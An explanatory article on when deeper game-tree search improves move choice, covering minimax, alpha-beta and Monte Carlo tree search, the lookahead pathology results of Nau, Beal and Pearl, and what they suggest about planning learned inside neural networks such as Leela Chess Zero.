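# When looking further ahead improves decisions, and what this predicts about planning learned by neural networks

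## What is lookahead, and how is its value measured?

Lookahead means choosing a move by examining the positions that could follow it, instead of judging only the present position. A chess player does this when thinking "if I take, she takes back", and programs for chess, checkers and Othello do it on a much larger scale. In these games both players see the whole board and there are no dice, so every position has a true value: a win for one side, a win for the other, or a draw. In principle, a program could find that value by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards, but chess has far too many lines for this. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position and games of about 40 moves a side, which gives some 10^120 lines from the opening position. A machine that checked one line every microsecond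 would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. Programs therefore look only part of the way ahead and estimate the values of the positions they reach.

### A search by hand

The game tree consists of all positions reachable from a starting position and the moves that connect them. A ply is one move by one player, so two plies make a full turn. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) traces the word to a 1959 paper by Arthur Samuel. The search depth is the number of plies a program examines before it estimates the value of the resulting position, and the branching factor is the number of moves available in a position.

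The estimate comes from an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position without searching further. Shannon's example for chess counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It then subtracts the opponent's total and adds small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement.

Suppose material is level, White has two possible moves, and Black has two replies to each. White can capture a rook with the queen. Black can then take the queen, which leaves White at 5 − 9 = −4, or play elsewhere, which leaves White at +5. White can instead capture an undefended pawn. Black can then play a quiet move, which leaves White at +1, or win a pawn back elsewhere, which leaves the score at 0.

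A one-ply search evaluates the positions right after White's move. Capturing the rook scores +5 and capturing the pawn scores +1, so White takes the rook. A two-ply search starts from the four final positions and works back. Black picks the lower number each time, so capturing the rook is worth −4 and capturing the pawn is worth 0. White picks the higher value and takes the pawn.

A backing-up rule turns estimates of later positions into an estimate of the present one. This example uses minimax, which assumes that each player picks the move with the best estimate for that player. It carries a single number up from the bottom of the tree, here the 0, and the other three have no effect on the final value. Because minimax doesn't average the estimates, the other three can't reduce a large error in that one.

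### What another ply costs

If every position has b moves, a search to depth d ends at b^d positions. Marsland gives chess a branching factor of about 35, so a four-ply search ends at about 1.5 million positions and a five-ply search at more than 52 million.

Alpha-beta pruning can skip much of that work and still return the same move and value as full minimax. In the example, if the program examines the pawn capture first, it finds that move worth 0. It then examines the rook capture, starting with the reply that takes the queen, and finds that reply worth −4. Black can therefore hold White to −4 or less after the rook capture. White can already get 0 from the pawn capture, so the program skips the fourth position, which cannot change the choice. The amount of work saved depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it began with the rook capture, it would have to evaluate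 all four positions.

If the search tries the best move first at every position, the number of final positions it examines falls to b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. That gives three positions in the example, and 2,449 for four plies of chess. The count grows roughly as b^(d/2), so perfect ordering about doubles the depth a program can reach with the same effort. Good programs come fairly close to this minimum. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) lists chess programs whose searches were 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimal size.

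An extra ply in chess then multiplies the effort by about √35, or nearly 6, on average. (The steps alternate between large and small because the formula treats odd and even depths differently.) If each ply adds the same amount of playing strength, so does each sixfold increase in computing, and strength rises with the logarithm of effort. Doubling the speed of a chess program lets it search about 0.4 of a ply deeper. The gain is about 0.6 of a ply in Othello, where Plaat and colleagues put the branching factor at 10, and about 1.3 plies in checkers, where the average is near 3. Playing strength can therefore rise equally per ply in two games but very unequally per doubling of computing.

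Alpha-beta programs search most lines to a similar depth and depend on a decent evaluation function for the positions where the search stops. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which became well known through the game of Go, instead grows a tree by repeated sampling. Winands, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describes four steps that the program repeats until time runs out: walk down the tree built so far, play the game out from there with random or semi-random moves, add a new position to the tree, and carry the result back up the path. A position's value is the average of the results that passed through it. In UCT, the most widely used form, the program walks down the tree by choosing the move with the highest v + C√(ln N / n), where v is the move's average result, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position above, and C is a constant. The second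 term is a bonus for rarely tried moves. Because the program chooses moves this way, the tree grows unevenly. Browne, Powley and colleagues (2012), in *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods*, consider it a great benefit that the basic method doesn't need to evaluate intermediate positions. Averaging can give different values from minimax. In the example, sampling Black's replies equally would rate both of White's moves at +0.5, and the averages approach the minimax values of −4 and 0 only as the samples concentrate on Black's better replies. In the neural versions that *Beyond Games* (2023) reviews, an estimate of the new position's value replaces the play-out.

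### Four measures of the benefit

The most direct measure is the probability that the search picks a correct move, meaning one that is best by the true values. This requires knowing the true values, so the measure suits small artificial games and solved endgames. It is also the natural measure for lookahead pathology, in which deeper search "degrades the quality of the decision" (Nau, 1983). Levene and Fenner define pathology more strictly for one simple model, requiring that the probability of a correct move fall towards that of a random choice as depth increases.

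A second measure is the error in the backed-up value, which is the difference between the value the search returns and the true value. Researchers usually square this difference, average it over many positions and take the square root.

When nobody knows the correct moves, researchers can measure the value of lookahead by having a program play a copy of itself that searches less deeply. Ken Thompson did this with his chess program Belle, and the version that searched eight plies beat the seven-ply version by 16½ points to 3½. Kaindl's *Minimaxing Theory and Practice* reprints the results. Such a match tests whole games under real conditions, but it gives the deeper player several times more computation, so a lopsided score does not show that searching deeper was the best use of it.

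Elo ratings, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, put such scores on a common scale. A player's expected score, with a draw counted as half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the player's rating lead. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 about 76%, and a lead of 400 about 91%. The eight-ply Belle had a rating of 2320 and the seven-ply version 2052. For that difference of 268 points the formula gives 82%, and the actual score was 82.5%. Only differences within one pool of players carry meaning. A rating from a program's matches against itself is not comparable with a human player's, and neither measures the distance from perfect play.

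These measures can give different results. Kaindl notes that the primary interest is usually the move, not the value of the tree. Adding 10 to every estimate in the worked example makes the error in the value very large, but White still takes the pawn. A small error can do more damage if it affects the estimate for only one of two nearly equal moves and reverses their order.

Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, found the first kind of disagreement in a real chess endgame, king and rook against king. They started with a database of the exact number of moves White needs to force checkmate in each of 28,056 positions. They added random noise to these numbers, used the result as an evaluation function, and ran minimax to depths of up to 32 plies. When the noise was modest (a standard deviation below three moves), the error in the backed-up values fell only slightly with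 depth at best, and at some noise levels it rose. But when they played out 25,233 positions against perfect defence, White's play improved with depth until it levelled off, except at the lowest noise level, where it was almost perfect without any search.

The explanation is that a program picking the best of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too optimistic. Suppose two positions are both ten moves from checkmate, and noise adds or subtracts one move with equal chance. White picks the smaller estimate, which is 9 in three cases out of four and 11 in the fourth, an average of 9.5. White's choices at the bottom of the tree therefore make the backed-up values too optimistic. But this bias shifts all of White's options by roughly the same amount, so their order mostly stays the same. When Sadikov and colleagues subtracted the bias, the remaining error fell sharply with depth for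 the modest noise levels. Reporting only the raw error in backed-up values can thus make a helpful search look harmful.

A small change in the probability of a correct move can also change the match score substantially, because a game involves many moves. If a player chose correctly 95% of the time, independently at each move, they would play 40 moves without a mistake in only 13% of games. At 99%, they would do so in 67% of games. Opponents fail to punish many mistakes, so real scores change less than this, but a few percentage points per move can still decide a match.

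### Networks that choose moves

Shannon wrote his evaluation function by hand, but many modern programs learn theirs as neural networks. A value network estimates how good a position is, for example as a probability of winning, and a policy network assigns a probability to each legal move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, combined the two with MCTS, using the policy output to steer the search towards plausible moves and the value output to score new positions. A policy network can also play without search by taking the move it rates most probable. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network of the engine Leela Chess Zero without search. Playing this way, the network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

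Such a network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights; the Leela network has 109 million of them. A procedure called gradient descent sets these weights. Each training position has a target, such as the move that a strong search chose, and a loss, which is high when the network gives the target a low probability. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over a very large number of positions. The procedure contains no instruction to plan, and the loss usually depends only on the output, so a collection of pattern rules gets the same loss as a small search that produces the same probabilities.

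A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The position enters as a list of numbers, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives the answer. The Leela network has 15 layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but the network always takes 15 successive steps, however hard the position is. A minimax program can use extra time to search another ply, but a single forward pass cannot add layers, so any planning has to fit into those 15.

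### Search outside the network and inside it

AlphaZero's search is external. Ordinary code builds the tree, calls the network for estimates and backs them up. The programmer can inspect that tree and give the search more time. Internal lookahead is computation inside the network that represents future moves or states and uses them to choose the present move. It counts as internal search if it compares several candidate futures rather than following one. Programmers don't write this computation, so researchers have to look for it by reading or altering the numbers that pass between layers. Jenner and colleagues found signs of it in Leela, where information about a player's next move after the opponent's reply affects the choice of the current one. Even when a network looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in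 which learned preferences override lookahead.

Language models complicate the division because they run a forward pass for every token (a word or piece of a word) that they write. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, built two versions of search. In the external version, an MCTS program queries the model. In what they call internal search, the model writes out a search tree as text before it outputs a move. The written tree spans many forward passes and anyone can read it, whereas lookahead inside a single pass leaves no such record.

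An experimenter can add a ply to an external search and measure the result, but network training has no setting for search depth. Gradient descent makes small changes to the weights in directions that lower the loss, so knowing when another ply improves a search program's decisions does not settle whether training rewards a network for learning to compute that ply.

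## How can searching deeper lead to worse decisions?

Until about 1980, people who wrote game programs almost universally agreed that searching one level deeper improves the choice of move. Their evidence was that programs that searched deeper won more often. When Dana Nau wrote *Quality of Decision Versus Depth of Search on Game Trees* (1979), he knew of no theoretical study of whether deeper search improves decisions. He found an infinite class of game trees in which searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random.

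In *The Nature of Minimax Search*, Beal (1999) describes reaching a similar result independently. In a 1980 paper, he tried to calculate how much more reliable a value becomes when a program backs it up from further down the search tree, and found that it becomes slightly less reliable.

A deeper search has more information, but it can still lead to worse decisions. Nau argued that the extra information consists of estimates, that many of these are wrong, and that in some trees the errors outweigh whatever is accurate in them. Beal's model is simple enough to show this happening one ply at a time.

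### Following an error up the tree

Beal reduces a game to wins and losses, under five assumptions:

1. Every position offers the same number of moves, b.
2. Every position is a win for one player or the other, and the evaluation function returns only "won" or "lost".
3. The true values obey minimax, so a player has a won position if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
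4. The share of positions lost for the player to move is the same at every level of the tree.
5. The evaluation function makes mistakes at random, with a fixed probability that does not depend on how the true values lie in the tree.

He adds a sixth, that mistakes are rare compared with 1/b, which simplifies the algebra. The exact calculation can do without it.

It helps to judge every position from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Let k be the share of positions that are lost for that player. A position is lost only if all b moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, who moves next. Assumption 4 then requires

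k = (1 − k)^b.

For b = 2 the solution is k = 0.382, so the player to move is losing in about 38% of positions.

Let p be the probability that a program scores a lost position as won (a false win), and let q be the probability that it scores a won position as lost (a false loss). Beal used one error rate for both. The program then backs its scores up by one ply.

Take a lost position. All b of its moves lead to positions that the opponent is winning, and the program must score every one of them correctly. A single false loss among them looks like a winning move. The probability of a false win one level up is therefore

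p' = 1 − (1 − q)^b.

In a won position, suppose that j of the moves win and the other b − j lose. The program overlooks the win only if it misjudges all j winning moves, each with probability p, and makes no lucky mistake on the others. Averaging over the possible values of j gives

q' = 1/(1 − k) × Σ C(b, j) k^j (1 − k)^(b−j) × p^j (1 − q)^(b−j), summed from j = 1 to b.

Here C(b, j) is the number of ways to pick j moves out of b, and the division by 1 − k restricts the average to won positions. With two moves the sum has only two terms:

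q' = 2kp(1 − q) + k²p²/(1 − k).

Suppose both kinds of error have probability 0.10 where the search stops. One level up, p' = 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and q' is 0.071. Since 38.2% of positions are lost and 61.8% are won, the total error rate is 0.382 × 0.19 + 0.618 × 0.071, or about 0.117. Applying the same formulas to the new values gives a total error rate of 0.141 at the next level. The table continues the calculation. Its last column gives the probability of picking the wrong move when one of two moves wins and the other loses.

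| Plies backed up | False wins (p) | False losses (q) | All errors | Wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.071 | 0.117 | 0.131 |
| 2 | 0.137 | 0.143 | 0.141 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 0.266 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.180 | 0.201 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

The errors grow because so few positions have more than one winning move. With b = 2, 38% of positions are lost, and misjudging either move is enough to make the score wrong. Another 47% have exactly one winning move, and misjudging it usually makes the program miss the win. In the remaining 15%, both moves win, so the program misses the win only if it misjudges both.

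When errors are rare, products of two error probabilities are negligible, and the formulas for b = 2 shrink to p' ≈ 2q and q' ≈ 2kp. Applying both steps gives p'' ≈ 4kp and q'' ≈ 4kq. Every two plies of search therefore multiply a small error rate by 4 × 0.382 = 1.528, which is a factor of about 1.24 per ply. (The worked example grows a little more slowly because an error rate of 10% isn't small.)

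For other branching factors, the error rate grows by a factor of bk/(1 − k) per ply. Beal calculates this factor as 1.62 for five moves, 1.97 for ten and 2.82 for forty. For 35 moves, roughly the number in chess, it is 2.73. At that rate, a four-ply search would err about once in 180 positions if its evaluation function erred once in 10,000. Beal knew that real chess programs do not behave this way. He called the result "disappointing", concluded that his model lacked some essential property of real games, and listed six possible causes.

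One of the six was that he had measured errors in the values rather than in the choice of move, but here searching deeper makes the choice of move worse too. If one move wins and the other loses, the program picks the loser when it misjudges both, which has probability pq. When it misjudges exactly one, the two moves get the same score and it picks at random. The total probability of a wrong choice is therefore ½(p + q). In the example, this rises from 10% for a one-ply search to 19% for a five-ply search and about 37% for a ten-ply search, and eventually reaches 50%, the same as guessing.

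Most of those wrong choices are random picks between two moves with the same score. Such ties occur in 18% of cases at one ply and 57% at ten plies.

### How much better would distant evaluations have to be?

Beal's assumption of a fixed error rate looks like the weak point, because a deeper search evaluates positions nearer the end of the game, which ought to be easier to judge. But with two moves per position, each ply multiplies small errors by about 1.24, so the evaluation function's own error rate has to fall by about 19% with every ply just to keep the final error rate from rising. Over ten plies, the function would have to make about one-eighth as many mistakes for the deeper search to be as accurate as the shallower one.

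The computer scientist Judea Pearl derived in 1983 that to avoid pathology in trees like these, evaluation error must shrink exponentially with depth, which means falling by the same percentage at every ply. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, reports Pearl's requirement as a reduction of more than 50% at each successive depth, for a certain class of games and a wide class of evaluation functions. By the formula for Beal's model, error must fall by more than 50% per ply once positions offer eleven or more moves.

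This requirement is hard to meet, but not impossible. An evaluation function that gets gradually better towards the end of the game can still fail it, because far from the end it may improve too slowly to offset the growth of errors.

### Nau's theorem

Beal's program has only two possible scores, so it often gives the same one twice. The theorem in *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) also covers finer evaluation functions, with any finite number of scores from 0 up to some whole number r.

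It concerns trees with a very regular shape. A position is critical if the choice of move affects who wins. In the tree G(m, n), every critical position has m moves that keep the win and n that throw it away, and everywhere else all m + n moves lead to the same result. The evaluation function errs independently at each position, with the same distribution of errors throughout, and its errors on won and lost positions mirror each other. Under those conditions, as the search depth grows without limit, the probability of a correct choice at a critical position tends to

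m/(m + n).

A player who chose moves at random would do equally well. The theorem holds for almost every distribution of errors and for all but finitely many pairs m and n. Nau plotted five evaluation functions for the simplest tree, G(1, 1), and all five move towards 0.5.

The cause is again ties. Ignoring who is really winning, suppose a tree has two moves per position and each position at the bottom gets the top score with probability x, independently of the others. One level up, a player takes the higher of two scores, so the probability of the top score is 1 − (1 − x)². At the next level, the opponent takes the lower of two scores, which squares that probability. If x starts at 0.5, the probability is 0.56 after two levels, 0.77 after six and 0.98 after ten. By then, both moves get the top score about 96% of the time, and in those cases the program can't use the scores to choose between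 them.

If x starts at 0.3, the probability falls instead, reaching about 0.015 after ten levels. The dividing line between rising and falling is 0.382, which is also the value of k in Beal's model. Unless the scores start exactly on that line, alternately taking the higher and the lower of two independent numbers pushes nearly all of them to one side.

Nau's 1983 paper doesn't require the special shape of G(m, n) and allows the errors to depend on one another to some extent. Its two main conditions are that every position, even a lost one, has at least some fixed chance of getting the top score, and that knowing the scores of other positions at the same level cuts that chance by no more than a fixed factor. The dividing line falls towards zero as the branching factor grows, so with enough moves per position, any such evaluation function starts above it. Deeper search then makes it increasingly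 likely that all the moves tie at the top score.

Neither theorem applies to a search that reaches the end of the game, because that search uses true results instead of estimates and returns a correct move. The trees G(m, n) are infinite, but cutting them off at any depth produces finite games in which decisions grow more random as the search deepens, until it reaches the final positions. The theorems imply that a deepening search slowly loses whatever advantage over guessing the evaluation function gave it, not that it becomes worse than guessing. Nau believed that most game trees contain a tendency of this kind and that other factors override it in most games.

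### A game anyone can play

These results could still be due to the invented error rates. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) therefore analysed an actual game, with an evaluation function that a sensible programmer might write. Pearl had devised the game to study search efficiency, not pathology.

The board is a square grid with sides of 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two, and a random draw puts a 1 or a 0 in each square. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away. The second player does the same horizontally, and they alternate until one square remains. The player who moved last wins if that square holds a 1 and loses if it holds a 0. Nau set the probability of a 1 at 0.382, because with any other value the same side nearly always has a forced win on a large board. He extended the game to odd numbers of moves by making the board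 twice as wide as it is tall.

The evaluation function counts the 1s. The count is a reasonable guide because more 1s are better for the last player, but it doesn't reflect where they are. Suppose four squares remain, two of them hold a 1, and the opponent is about to keep one column. The count is 2 wherever the 1s are, but the winner depends on their positions. If both 1s are in the same column, the opponent keeps the other column and wins. If each column has a 1, the last player wins whatever the opponent does.

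Nau derived the exact probabilities of choosing correctly at positions where one half of the board wins and the other loses, so a random guess would be right half the time. Some of these probabilities are listed below. A dash means the search depth is greater than the number of moves left.

| Search depth (plies) | 5 moves left | 7 moves left | 10 moves left | 15 moves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
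| 1 | 0.849 | 0.765 | 0.675 | 0.588 |
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.769 | 0.666 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.893 | 0.773 | 0.663 | 0.574 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.790 | 0.658 | 0.568 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.806 | 0.658 | 0.563 |
| 6 | – | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.559 |
| 7 | – | 1.000 | 0.656 | 0.555 |
| 8 | – | – | 0.581 | 0.552 |
| 9 | – | – | 1.000 | 0.546 |
| 13 | – | – | – | 0.501 |
| 14 | – | – | – | 1.000 |

Looking further ahead tends to help when seven or fewer moves are left. In longer games it increasingly hurts, though not at every step. With ten moves left, for example, searching to the seventh ply recovers a little of the accuracy lost at the sixth. The jump to 1.000 comes when the search gets within one move of the end. Only two squares remain at that point, and the last player wins if either holds a 1, so the count is enough to determine the winner.

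The calculation stops at fifteen moves because the computation required grows exponentially. Nau tried sixteen, and the computer crashed after about 48 hours of processing. He expected the same pattern in longer games but had no proof. To check the results, he simulated 3,200 random boards for each length from three to fourteen moves, and the simulated results were within 4% of the calculated ones.

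Searching deeper leads to worse decisions in Pearl's game even though the evaluation function becomes more accurate towards the end. A one-ply search that chooses by the count alone is right 59% of the time with fifteen moves left, 67% with ten, 85% with five and always with two. Nau describes this as an exponential gain in accuracy. The result counts against a suggestion, made by some readers of his earlier work, that chess escapes pathology because its evaluation functions improve towards the end of the game.

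Pearl's condition suggests why. With two moves per position, error must fall by about 19% per ply for deeper search to break even. The error of a one-ply choice falls by only about 3% of its value between fifteen and fourteen moves from the end, by 17% between seven and six, and by 23% between six and five. The improvement therefore passes the break-even rate at roughly the distance where deeper search starts to help. The match is loose because the 19% figure applies to rare errors and these are common, but Pearl's condition fits the table better than the idea that any improvement towards the end is enough for deeper search to help.

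The strangest entry is the 0.501 for a thirteen-ply search with fifteen moves left. This search is one ply short of perfect play, yet its result is almost exactly a coin toss. It evaluates boards of four squares, where the count can only range from 0 to 4. A count of 2 or more has probability 0.49, above the threshold of 0.382, and a count of 3 or more has probability 0.16, below it. Twelve levels of alternating choices push the first probability almost to 1 and the second almost to 0. More than 99% of the backed-up scores are therefore exactly 2, the only count that leaves the winner in doubt.

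Deeper search is more likely to worsen decisions when each position offers more moves, as one would expect from the 1983 theorem, although the count of 1s doesn't meet all of the theorem's conditions. Nau simulated versions of the game in which each player cuts the board into more than two pieces and keeps one. With seven moves left, searching five plies ahead instead of one raised the share of correct choices from 76% to 81% when there were two pieces, but lowered it from 59% to 54% when there were five. Pathology can therefore appear even in short games if each position offers enough moves.

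All these results assume that the values of neighbouring positions are independent. Pearl's game fills each square with a separate random draw, so knowing that one half of a board is winning tells you nothing about the other half. Beal's model also assigns wins and losses independently. In chess, by contrast, a single move usually leaves most of the position unchanged. When Nau kept the rules of Pearl's game and still evaluated positions by counting squares, but filled the board so that neighbouring positions had similar strength, the pathology disappeared.

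## Why does deeper search usually help in real games?

Nau removed the pathology from Pearl's game by changing how the board is filled. Each move in the game tree gets a random value of +1 or −1, and a position's strength is the sum of the values along the path to it. A final square holds a 1 if its strength is positive and a 0 otherwise. Two squares separated only by the last cut share all their earlier moves, so they usually hold the same number.

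With fourteen moves left, the probability of a correct choice on the new boards rises from 88% for a one-ply search to 98% for a twelve-ply search. On boards filled independently, the same increase in depth lowers it from 62% to 50%. The comparison is imperfect because the count of 1s is also a much better guide to the winner on the new boards, as the one-ply figures show.

### Neighbouring positions resemble each other

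Local similarity is the degree to which neighbouring positions in a game tree have similar true values. Beal's model has none, and in 1982 Beal, and separately Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, concluded that this was why the model failed to match real games.

*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) calculates how one ply of search changes the error rate when each position has two moves. A 10% error rate becomes 19% if both moves lose, 9% if exactly one wins and 1% if both win. The 1% case is more common when neighbouring positions are similar, because a player who has one winning move then tends to have two.

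Beal's revised trees included a share s of positions whose moves all lead to the same result. The other positions had independent moves, as before. Two plies of search then multiply a small error rate by 4(1 − s)k, where k is again the share of positions that are lost for the player to move. This factor is 1.528 when s = 0, as in Beal's original model. It falls to 1 when s reaches about 0.42, and deeper search makes errors rarer when s is higher than that.

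Pearl doubted that chess has enough similarity for this. He pointed out that a single bad move can ruin most strong chess positions. Measurements by Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give him some support. They sampled positions 10 and 36 plies into games and used 20-ply searches by the chess engine Stockfish to decide who was winning. In 40–50% of the positions where the player to move was ahead, more than 90% of the moves other than the best one would put the opponent ahead.

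That figure probably overstates how often a move throws away a win. The method ignores draws and records only which side the engine prefers, so a slip from slightly better to slightly worse counts as a change of winner. The distribution is more informative. At 36 plies, in most positions either almost every alternative move is safe or almost every one is a mistake. Local similarity in chess is therefore uneven, and some parts of the tree may resemble Beal's model much more than other parts do.

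### Early endings and forced moves

Pearl's explanation was that real games don't have the uniform structure of the mathematical trees. Sadikov and colleagues quote him as saying that real games are "riddled with early terminal positions", which players know as blunders, pitfalls or traps. A search that reaches checkmate gets an exact value there, and positions shortly before checkmate are easier to judge than most. When Pearl added endings at random throughout his trees, the pathology disappeared.

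Such endings would have to be common to stop errors from growing on their own. Suppose a share t of the positions at every level are endings with exact values, won and lost in the usual proportion. This multiplies the error that reaches the next level up by 1 − t. With two moves per position, errors otherwise grow by a factor of 1.24 per ply, so t has to be at least 19% to stop the growth. With 35 moves, the growth factor is 2.73 and t has to be at least 63%. Far fewer than 63% of the positions a chess search visits are endings, so if traps are the explanation, most of the benefit has to come from reliable values at positions some way before the end of the game.

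Endings limit the growth of errors much more effectively if the number of moves also varies. In 1983, Gérard Michon dropped Beal's assumption that every position has the same number of moves. Suppose half of all positions have one move, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. The average is still two, but small errors no longer grow. A position with only one move passes an error up the tree without multiplying it, and a position with many moves often has several that win, so misjudging one of them does no harm.

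The same result holds for any average, as long as the numbers of moves follow this kind of geometric distribution. A few endings are then enough to make deeper search reduce errors. With an average of 35 moves, if one position in 36 is an ending that is lost for the player to move, such as checkmate, the error rate falls by about 16% per ply. Chess is less favourable than this because the number of legal moves varies much less. But a check often leaves only a handful of replies, and searches encounter many checks.

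### Scores finer than won and lost

Luštrek, Bratko and Gams found in 2005 that pathology can disappear without any of these changes. Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* summarises their model, in which trees have a fixed number of moves per position, no early endings and no similarity between neighbours. Unlike in Beal's model, true values are real numbers, and the evaluation function returns the true value plus random noise of the same size everywhere in the tree. In a simulation of 10,000 trees, each ten plies deep with two moves per position and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, deeper search did not make the results worse.

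If the final positions have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, backing those values up by minimax removes most of the extreme ones. The minimising player chooses a very high value only if the alternative is also very high, and the maximising player avoids very low values in the same way. After ten levels, 70% of the values lie within 0.05 of 0.382, the dividing line from the previous section, compared with only 10% of the values at the final positions.

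A position counts as won for the maximising player if its value is above the line. Near the root, where the game is still undecided, noise of 0.1 often moves an estimate across the line. Far down the tree, most positions are clearly won or lost, so the same noise rarely moves an estimate across it. The table gives the error rates under these assumptions.

| Search depth (plies) | Wrong winner where the search stops | Wrong winner at the root after backing up | The same, if the evaluation always errs 8% of the time |
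|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 36% | 8% |
| 2 | 30% | 35% | 11% |
| 4 | 23% | 35% | 16% |
| 6 | 17% | 34% | 21% |
| 8 | 12% | 33% | 26% |
| 10 | 8% | 32% | 32% |

The error in the third column falls by only four percentage points over ten plies of search. The two effects nearly cancel, and for very small noise they would cancel exactly. With two moves per position, the values cluster more tightly around the dividing line by a factor of 1.24 for each ply up the tree, and backing up multiplies small errors by the same factor in Beal's model. Fixed noise therefore gives an evaluation function that improves with depth at the rate Pearl's condition requires.

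The remaining gain comes from moves with nearly equal values. Suppose the better of two moves is worth 0.50 and the other 0.48. If noise lowers the first estimate to 0.40 and leaves the second alone, the maximising player chooses the second move, and the error shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02. If noise raises the first estimate to 0.60, the player still chooses the first move and the full error remains. According to Luštrek, the second move's estimate reduces the error more often than it increases it, so each level of minimax brings the backed-up value a little closer to the true one.

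The pathology returns in the last column, where the evaluation function misidentifies the winner 8% of the time at every depth and searching ten plies quadruples the error rate. But the values at the root are packed about eight times as tightly as those at the bottom, so keeping the error at 8% at the root requires noise of about 0.012 instead of 0.1. Holding the win/loss error fixed, as Beal did, therefore gives shallow searches a far more precise evaluation function than deep ones.

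Real evaluation functions may not be equally noisy everywhere. In 1982, Nau described those for chess as notoriously inaccurate in the endgame, and noise that increased towards the end of the game could cancel the small advantage in the table. Programs have changed since then. More recently, Nguyen and Ramanujan compared Stockfish's evaluations without search with the results of 20-ply searches, for about 100,000 positions from each of two sampling methods. The scores of won and lost positions overlapped considerably, especially in positions from strong play, and didn't follow the bell curve that models of this kind assume. Luštrek's model shows that similarity isn't strictly necessary, but not that deeper search would help in real games without it.

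### Branching, similarity and granularity together

Evaluation functions in real programs can return only a limited number of distinct values, called their granularity. If granularity is too low, the pathology reappears even in Luštrek's model. Minimax removes the highest and lowest scores level by level until only two are left, and from there the search behaves much as in Beal's model. This happens faster when the number of moves per position, b, is larger, because each level keeps only one score out of b.

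Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues (2007), in *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, measured how many possible position values are needed to avoid the pathology, in which deeper search produces more wrong moves. They compared the share of wrong moves after five-ply and one-ply searches, in trees without local similarity and with noise of 0.1. The pathology disappeared at 11 values when positions had two moves, 23 with five moves and 85 with nine.

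They then made neighbouring positions more alike. This reduced the pathology by an amount that depended on how they built the trees. With one method, some pathology remained even at the highest degree of similarity. With another, it persisted only when there were many moves per position. Neighbouring positions can apparently be similar in several ways, and a single number for similarity isn't enough to predict whether deeper search will help.

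Earlier researchers disagreed about whether finer scores prevent pathology. Bratko and Gams, and Pearl, concluded that they do not. Anton Scheucher and Hermann Kaindl found in 1998 that errors fell sharply with depth when the evaluation function had many values. But their trees, like Nau's second game, added up values along each path, so neighbouring positions had similar values as well as fine scores.

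Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought the explanations together. In several kinds of artificial tree, pathology was more likely, and more severe, with a high branching factor, low local similarity and low granularity. They also argued that some other proposals are special cases of local similarity, including the proposals that pathology disappears if enough positions have reliable evaluations and that it disappears if different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

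They then tested these trends in real games. Zuckerman and colleagues report the main figures:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Two chess endgames | Deeper search helps overall, but 5.5–9.2% of positions are pathological |
| Kalah, with modified rules | Pathology throughout the game when the branching factor is high enough |
| 8-puzzle | 19.7% of positions are pathological |

Kalah, in which players move seeds around a board of pits, was the first real game to show consistent pathology. This means the effect isn't confined to boards filled with random numbers. But Nau and colleagues had modified the game to make the experiments easier, so the result doesn't show that players of ordinary kalah should look less far ahead. The endgame figures are easier to interpret. Even where searching deeper is the right policy, a shallower search would have chosen better in some positions.

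The 8-puzzle has only one player, who slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. In *Search Pathology of 8-Puzzle*, Piltaver, Luštrek and Gams calculated the true distance to the solution for all 181,440 solvable positions, added noise and rounded the results to a limited number of values. Looking five moves ahead led to more wrong moves than looking one move ahead when there were fewer than 10 values, and to fewer when there were 10 or more.

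Piltaver and colleagues also changed which moves were legal, which gave them 126 versions of the puzzle. Higher similarity went with slightly less pathology, although the versions differed little in this respect. The branching factor had no clear effect. They point out that the versions also differed in other ways, such as the length of the longest solution, so the lack of a clear effect is weak evidence against the trend in the artificial trees. Of the three factors, granularity has the clearest support in this puzzle.

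Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every game either player can win has some local pathology, because searching one ply deeper always raises the chance of misjudging a position in which every move loses. But a player in such a position has no winning move to miss, so the extra error matters only when it passes up the tree and affects an earlier choice.

### An endgame that seemed to have everything

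Sadikov and colleagues studied king and rook against king and concluded, from the raw error in their backed-up values, that similarity and traps together can't explain why minimax works. This endgame should be an easy case for those explanations, because neighbouring positions are alike and White can blunder the rook away within two moves.

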